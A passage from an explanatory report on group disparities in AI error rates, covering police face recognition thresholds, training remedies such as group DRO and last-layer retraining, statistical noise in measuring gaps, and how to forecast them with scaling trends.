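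It is hard to know how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed every false positive and only about 8% of the correct matches. If police searches worked the same way, most of the lost leads would have been wrong. But police pictures are often worse than the volunteers' photographs, so the change probably removed more than 8% of the correct matches. Forces could have checked by following up a sample of the lost leads, but the council's documents, as Wilding and Boffey describe them, give only the number of leads. The Home Office and the council would not say which threshold forces use now.

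The National Physical Laboratory also calculated who would be the top candidate if police searched for equal numbers of absent people from each group. The figures below combine its estimates of how often a search returns anyone and who that person is.

| Setting | Black women wrongly suggested, per 100 searches | White men wrongly suggested, per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 20 | 13 |
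| Threshold of 0.70 | 13 | 1 |

Both groups are better off with the threshold, but the ratio between them rises from 1.5 to about 9. In practice the result also depends on whom the police search for, because false matches mostly come from the same group as the suspect. If police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests, white men would make up 29% of the wrong suggestions at this threshold and Black women 9%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of suspects can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

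### Changing how a model learns

The owner of a system can change its threshold without altering the model. A developer can change the training, and the simplest way is to *balance* the data, as in some of the earlier experiments with shortcuts. Each example gets the weight

weight = all examples ÷ (number of groups × examples in this group)

With 900 examples from group A and 100 from group B, each A example gets a weight of 0.56 and each B example a weight of 5, so the groups count equally. Resampling, which repeats examples from B or leaves out some from A, has a similar effect.

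Balancing takes account of a group's size but not of how badly the model serves it. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are, for whichever group has the highest loss. It usually works as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Measure the model's average loss for each group on a batch of examples.
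3. Multiply each group's weight by *e*^(step size × loss), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss, and go back to step 2.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With a step size of 1, their weights become 0.31 and 0.69. Developers use much smaller steps, so the weights change gradually. Training then focuses more on reducing the second group's loss until another group's loss is higher. This can go wrong if the second group's loss is high because its labels are noisy. Its weight will keep growing even though the model cannot improve on that group, and the model will perform worse on the others.

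The third remedy, *retraining the last layer*, assumes that the network has already learned the features it needs but uses them badly. A network trained on Waterbirds may represent both the bird's shape and the background, while its last layer relies mostly on the background. After ordinary training, the developer freezes the rest of the network and fits a new last layer on a small balanced set of examples, in which the background no longer predicts the answer. The new layer therefore has to give more weight to the shape. This takes little compute because the last layer is a tiny part of the network. In the earlier experiment with household objects, retraining the last layer on photographs from the homes themselves also narrowed the gap between Europe and Africa.

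### What 20 methods achieved

*Change is Hard* compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, using more than 10,000 trained models. In the main comparison, the developer did not know which group any example belonged to, as is common in practice, so the methods could balance the data only by answer, such as "sick" or "healthy". The table gives worst-group accuracy for the three remedies on five of the datasets.

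| Test | Ordinary training | Resampling | Group DRO | Retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 70.0% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 74.1% | 68.3% | 73.7% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 74.3% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6% | 67.5% | 67.4% | 67.1% |
| NICO++ (objects in varied settings) | 35.0% | 30.6% | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Average of all 12 datasets | 59.9% | 64.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |

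The three methods with the best averages all trained the last layer separately. Four of the others did worse than ordinary training.

Whether a method helped depended on the cause of the gap. Many methods helped when the model was using a shortcut or when one answer was much rarer than the other. They did little when a group was simply scarce in the training data, and nothing when it was missing altogether, as some groups in NICO++ are. Retraining the last layer gave a three-point gain on NICO++, but that is within the margin of error. A new last layer cannot use features that the earlier layers never learned. Scarce and missing groups most resemble a small language or a country with few photographs online.

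Balancing the data while the earlier layers were learning helped scarce groups somewhat. More general progress also helped. Worst-group accuracy rose consistently when training started from networks pretrained on larger and more varied image collections, which fits the evidence on data curation in vision-language models.

One of the simplest and most useful remedies was to change how developers choose among the versions of a model saved during training. On six datasets, the version with the best overall accuracy had a worst-group accuracy 15 points below the highest of any saved version. Choosing by accuracy on whichever answer the model got wrong most often reduced this shortfall to 1.8 points, and it requires no information about groups. On CheXpert, it reduced the shortfall from 31 points to 0.4. Some gaps may therefore persist only because developers choose versions by overall accuracy.

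### What the worst group's gain can cost

*Change is Hard* also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are right, such as the share of patients it labels sick who really are sick.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients detected | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Healthy patients labelled sick | 20 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
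| Lower of the two accuracies | 50% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 93% | 80% |
| Precision | 71% | 31% |

The model's worst-group accuracy is much higher, but more than two-thirds of its "sick" labels are now wrong, and 160 more healthy people face needless tests. Worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show whether this is a good trade. It may be a good one for a dangerous disease with a cheap follow-up test and a poor one for a mild disease with a risky biopsy.

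This is different from levelling down, in which the better-served group gets worse results and nobody benefits. In the Cognitec figures, for example, a threshold of 0.80 gave false positives in 5.5% of searches for Black people and 0.04% of searches for white people. An operator could make the two rates equal by lowering the threshold for white people to somewhere between 0.70 and 0.75, but more innocent white people would become suspects and no Black person would be any safer. The companies in the 2018 audit did not level down, since their errors for lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell.

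A broader objection is that reducing errors for everyone matters more than making error rates equal. This is a good argument against judging a system only by the ratio of error rates between groups. In the police database, a threshold of 0.70 makes the ratio between Black women and white men six times as high as it is with no threshold. But the threshold protects both groups from errors, so removing it for the sake of equality would be perverse.

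The objection does not support the police chiefs' decision to return to the lower threshold, though. That decision could only raise the risk of a false match, and it did so in every group the stricter setting had protected. The police got more leads, and some victims of crime may have benefited. But adding up the benefits across everyone hides the fact that the people who bore the risk were mostly not the ones who gained.

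Applying one fixed standard to every group avoids some of these problems. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, suggests that live face recognition should usually give fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people who pass the camera. The National Physical Laboratory applied this standard to Corsight's software at a threshold of 50. With a watchlist of 18,000 faces, the expected rate met the standard overall (1 in 1,900) but not for Black women (about 1 in 375). With a watchlist of 1,800 faces, the expected rate for Black women was about 1 in 3,700. The laboratory judged the software equitable with the smaller watchlist but not with the larger one, although the ratio between the groups was the same in both.

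## How well can the future of a gap be forecast?

Forecasting a gap means forecasting two error rates, and a small mistake in either can make a shrinking gap look like a growing one. Researchers have methods for predicting how accurate a larger model will be, but most published checks of these methods look at accuracy on a whole test, such as a set of school science questions, rather than accuracy for each group of people. The same methods can work for groups, but the forecasts are usually much less certain.

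### A forecasting procedure

A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the groups, the test and the measure before looking at the latest results, and keep them the same throughout.
2. Collect each group's error rate for as many past models as possible, along with the number of cases behind it.
3. Fit a separate trend for each group, on a scale where past progress forms a roughly straight line. The logarithm of the error rate often works, as does the probit of accuracy.
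4. Fit each trend again with an error floor, and keep both versions if the data cannot tell them apart.
5. Leave the newest models out of the fit, predict their results and check how far off the predictions are.
6. Give an interval for the future gap as well as a best guess.

The floor can change a forecast a great deal. Suppose a group's error rate was 16%, 12% and 9% in three successive versions of a system. If errors keep falling by a quarter each time, the rate will be 3.8% three versions later. A curve with a floor of 4% fits the same results almost as well but predicts 5.4%. If the better-served group reaches 1% by then, the error ratio will be 3.8 or 5.4, depending on whether there is a floor, and three results are too few to show which is right.

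To calculate the interval, a forecaster can vary each past error rate at random within its margin of uncertainty, refit the trends, predict the gap, and repeat this a thousand times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the predicted gaps. If the predictions in step 5 missed by more than this method implies, the interval is too narrow.

### Why the average is not enough

In the next example, group A makes up 90% of the test and group B 10%. With each version, group A's errors halve, while group B's fall by a tenth.

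| Version | A's error | B's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 5% | 32.4% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 29.2% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 26.2% | 3.7% |

Someone who saw only the first two averages and assumed steady progress would predict 2.4% for version 5, but the actual average is 3.7%. Progress on the average slows because group B's errors fall slowly and grow from 18% to 70% of all errors. Even a perfect forecast of the average would reveal little about the gap, since the average would also be 3.7% if both groups had that error rate.

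### How many cases a forecast needs

Suppose a system makes 9 errors in 300 cases from a minority group, an error rate of 3%. The usual rough formula for a 95% interval is

error rate ± 1.96 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ cases)

This gives 1.1% to 4.9%. If the majority's error rate is 1% and its sample is so large that its uncertainty is negligible, the error ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 5. The rough formula also slightly understates the uncertainty when errors are rare. Wilson's method, a common alternative, gives 1.6% to 5.6%.

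Detecting a change is harder still. If the next version makes 6 errors in 300 new cases, the minority's error rate appears to have fallen from 3% to 2%, but the margin of error on that one-point fall is about 2.5 points either way. A test would need about 3,800 cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. Running both versions on the same cases usually reduces this number, because an unusually hard set of cases then affects both.

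Evaluators sometimes also have imperfect records of who belongs to which group. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) simulated this problem and found that a larger sample reduces random error but does not reduce the bias from wrong group labels. For very small groups, however, random error is likely to be larger than this bias. In the paper's survey data, groups such as American Indians and Alaska Natives often made up less than 1% of respondents.

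### The worst of many small groups

Chance also exaggerates gaps when an evaluator compares many groups and reports the worst one. Suppose 50 groups all have a true error rate of 10%. The table shows the highest and lowest rates that a test would measure on average.

| Cases per group | Highest error | Lowest error | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 4% | 13 points |
| 1,000 | 12.2% | 7.9% | 4.3 points |
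| 10,000 | 10.7% | 9.3% | 1.4 points |

The true gap is zero in every row. The false gap shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many cases. An evaluator who enlarged the test from 100 to 1,000 cases per group between two versions of a system would see the gap shrink by about two-thirds even if the system had not changed.

Noise can also make a gap seem to widen when it hasn't. If every group has a true error rate of 10% and 1,000 test cases, the highest measured rate will be about 1.5 times the lowest. If the true rate falls to 1% for every group, that ratio rises to more than 4, because each group now has only about ten errors. The group that did worst in the first test will also probably do better in the second by chance alone, which is why the first step is to choose the groups in advance.

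Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that six common ways of summarising gaps across groups all exaggerate them. They simulated 5,000 people divided equally into between 5 and 150 groups, and the exaggeration grew with the number of groups. They suggest measuring how much accuracy varies between groups and subtracting the part due to chance:

true variance ≈ observed variance − average sampling variance

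For a group with true accuracy *a* and *n* cases, the sampling variance of measured accuracy is *a* × (1 − *a*) ÷ *n*. With 50 cases per group and a true accuracy of 80%, each group's measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 5.7 points from chance alone.

Ordinary confidence intervals can show differences between groups where none exist. Evaluators often calculate them by redrawing cases at random from the same data, which adds a second round of noise. Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 100 equally well-served groups of 50 people. The standard 95% interval never included the true variance of zero, while a version that corrected for both rounds of noise included it 99.7% of the time.

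The correction can overturn a conclusion. On census records, the model seemed to detect high earners at clearly different rates depending on race and age, but after the correction, the results no longer ruled out equal rates. The oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people, which is too few to show whether the model serves them worse or equally well.

### How predictable is accuracy?

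Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on one. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, argue that small experiments can predict how well larger models will do, and their average results across many tasks follow a smooth trend. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* found that only 39% of their 46 tasks improved predictably. On the others, results got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend. A subgroup is more like one task than the average of 46, so its trend may be similarly hard to predict.

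Small changes in method also mattered. On a test of common sense, results rose and fell in one set of experiments but improved smoothly in another, which used some of the same training data but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In another case, a trend was invisible only because the models were too similar to one another. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* acknowledges that better techniques may overcome these difficulties.

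Later work is more encouraging. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained language models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a simple formula to their scores on 12 tests:

−log(accuracy) = *A* ÷ *C*^*α*

where *C* is training compute and *A* and *α* differ between tests. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. They then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any in the fit. The predictions missed by 2.0 points on average, ranging from 0.5 points on a science test to 5.6 on a test of school maths. A more flexible formula did better on half of the tests but slightly worse on average.

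These models all came from one developer, which used similar methods throughout. Results are harder to compare across companies because their models differ in many ways. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2025), in *Sloth*, address this by assuming that a few underlying skills explain scores on many tests in different model families. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a neural network on the past results of public models to predict later results. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve, and it also worked on model families absent from its training data.

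An average miss of 2 points is small for a test score but large for many gaps. If a forecaster expects error rates of 2% and 6%, and each forecast could be 2 points too high or too low, the gap could be anything from 0 to 8 points. The two misses may partly cancel, since a better training method often helps both groups, and forecasting the error ratio directly takes advantage of this.

Performance may be hardest to forecast for the people a system serves worst. Krajewski and colleagues left out results within 5 points of guessing because they were too noisy. In the tests described earlier, systems still scored close to that level in some small languages, such as Ewe, so a forecaster would have little usable data on them.

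The forecasts also extrapolate over fairly small increases in compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates further than most, predicting accuracy after 1.4 million training steps from the first 80,000, but this is only about 18 times as much compute.

Held and colleagues come closest to forecasting gaps between groups of people. They trained 255 language models and measured how well each predicted written English from different countries. With each tenfold increase in compute, Nigerian English fell a further 0.3–0.8% behind American English and Sri Lankan English a further 0.5–0.9%, while Canadian English gained 0.3–0.5%. If the trend for Nigerian English continued over a millionfold increase, its shortfall would grow by about 2 to 5 percentage points, but none of the checks above supports extrapolating nearly that far.

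Their results also show why testing at one model size can identify the wrong group as most at risk. Among models trained on one collection of text, the small ones did worse on Singaporean English than on Nigerian English, but the largest did worse on Nigerian English. A forecast also has to specify whether the model or its training text will grow. Making the models larger changed the gaps between countries, but giving one small model more text improved results for every country about equally.

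### New users and different standards

Even a reliable trend may not hold for people who start using the system later. Diaz and Madaio's argument matters most here, because each new group may have its own idea of a good result. They cite research showing that standard fairness measures, shaped partly by US discrimination law, can overlook caste and religion in India. They also point out that early adopters of a product tend to differ from later ones. If a speech recogniser's error rate falls from 10% to 8% for existing users while a new group starts using it and gets an error rate of 30%, the worst-group error rate triples, even though the system has not become worse for existing users.

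The best reply is to make narrower forecasts. A forecaster can follow the same groups over time and report new groups separately. In many tasks, people don't seriously dispute the standard of quality. Examples include judging whether two photographs show the same person or whether a biopsy found cancer. Where groups want different things, a forecaster can score each group's results by its own standard. For example, if a person with aphasia wants a tidy transcript and a therapist wants every hesitation included, each would have a separate error rate and trend.

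Held and colleagues show that forecasting a gap is partly practical, since they measured how performance on each country's English changed as models grew. Countries with more English speakers online tended to have more favourable trends, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84, which could help predict which groups will fall behind. But they judged every country by the single standard of how well a model predicts text, and they acknowledge that the connection between this standard and usefulness is not well understood.

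The reply also cannot help groups that no evaluator has thought to list, or settle what a system should do when it must give everyone the same answer. Diaz and Madaio's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a forecast that AI will get better "for everyone", but a weak reason to distrust a forecast about a named group, task and standard.

### When fairness measures disagree

Two forecasters can agree on every error rate and still disagree about whether a system will become fairer. Howard and colleagues compared two measures that combine false matches and false non-matches in face recognition. With equal weight on both kinds of error, the measures are

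Fairness Discrepancy Rate = 1 − ½ × (largest difference in false match rates + largest difference in false non-match rates)

Inequity Rate = √(ratio of highest to lowest false match rate × ratio of highest to lowest false non-match rate)

A perfectly even system scores 1 on both. The next table compares two versions of an imaginary system.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| False matches, group A | 0.001% | 0.01% |
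| False matches, group B | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| False non-matches, group A | 1% | 1% |
| False non-matches, group B | 1% | 3% |
| Fairness Discrepancy Rate | 0.9995 | 0.990 |
| Inequity Rate | 10 | 2.4 |

The new version is less fair by the first measure and much fairer by the second. False matches are so rare that even a hundredfold difference between groups barely changes the first measure. The second is a ratio, so it is unstable when errors are rare, and it is undefined if one group has no errors. Howard and colleagues proposed a third measure, based on the Gini coefficient, partly to avoid that problem.

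Which version is better depends on how people use the system, so it can't be determined by a formula. People in group B would probably prefer the new version for police searches, where a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, but might prefer the old one for unlocking a phone. Forecasters should therefore specify one kind of error and one measure in advance.

### When a test is too easy

A gap can seem to close because the test can no longer detect it. Suppose a model's true error rate is 0.1% for group A and 0.5% for group B, a fivefold difference. If 2% of the test's answer key is wrong, the measured rates will be about 2.1% and 2.5%, a ratio of only 1.2. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 22,000 cases per group.

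A perfect score on a small test, like Idemia's in the UK tests, can also hide a gap. Even with no errors in 300 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 1%. Harder questions help by lowering scores enough for differences to show. It helps too to check the answer key and to fit a trend that allows for a maximum score below 100%, which Krajewski and colleagues also tried.

A forecaster should use a harder test if the expected gap is smaller than either the test's margin of error or the share of its answer key known to be wrong.

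### Four questions that public data could settle

Each of these questions has a deadline of 31 December 2027.

1. **Will false matches become more even among the most accurate one-to-one face recognition algorithms?** The source is NIST's public table of false match results by group. Take the most accurate algorithm from each of the 20 leading developers, ranked by false non-match rate, and find the median of the worst group's false match rate divided by the geometric mean. The answer is yes if this median is at least 25% lower in the latest table at the deadline than in the table of 5 March 2025. The question is void if NIST has not updated the table or has changed the groups or the way it sets the threshold.

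2. **Will most leading face search algorithms have small gaps in false alarms?** NIST publishes false alarm rates for its search tests by sex and region of birth. Take the best algorithm from each of the ten developers with the lowest miss rates at a fixed threshold. The answer is yes if, for at least six of them, no group's false alarm rate is more than three times the rate for Eastern European women. The question is void if NIST stops publishing these rates or changes the groups.

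3. **Will a small language model do almost as well in Yoruba as in English?** The source is Anthropic's page of scores by language, and the measure is the Yoruba score as a percentage of the English score for the newest Haiku model. Haiku 5.5 scores 87.0%, which leaves more room for measurable progress than the company's larger models do. The answer is yes if the page shows at least 95% at the deadline. The question is void if the score comes from a test other than Global-MMLU.

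4. **Can smaller models predict the gaps between varieties of English in larger ones?** Held and colleagues have released all 255 of their models, and the test is the written part of the International Corpus of English. For each of the three training collections, fit the ratio of each country's error to the American error, leaving out the models with the largest compute budget. Then predict the ratios for those models, with 95% intervals. The answer is yes if at least 80% of the measured ratios fall within their intervals for every collection. The question is void if nobody publishes the calculation by the deadline.
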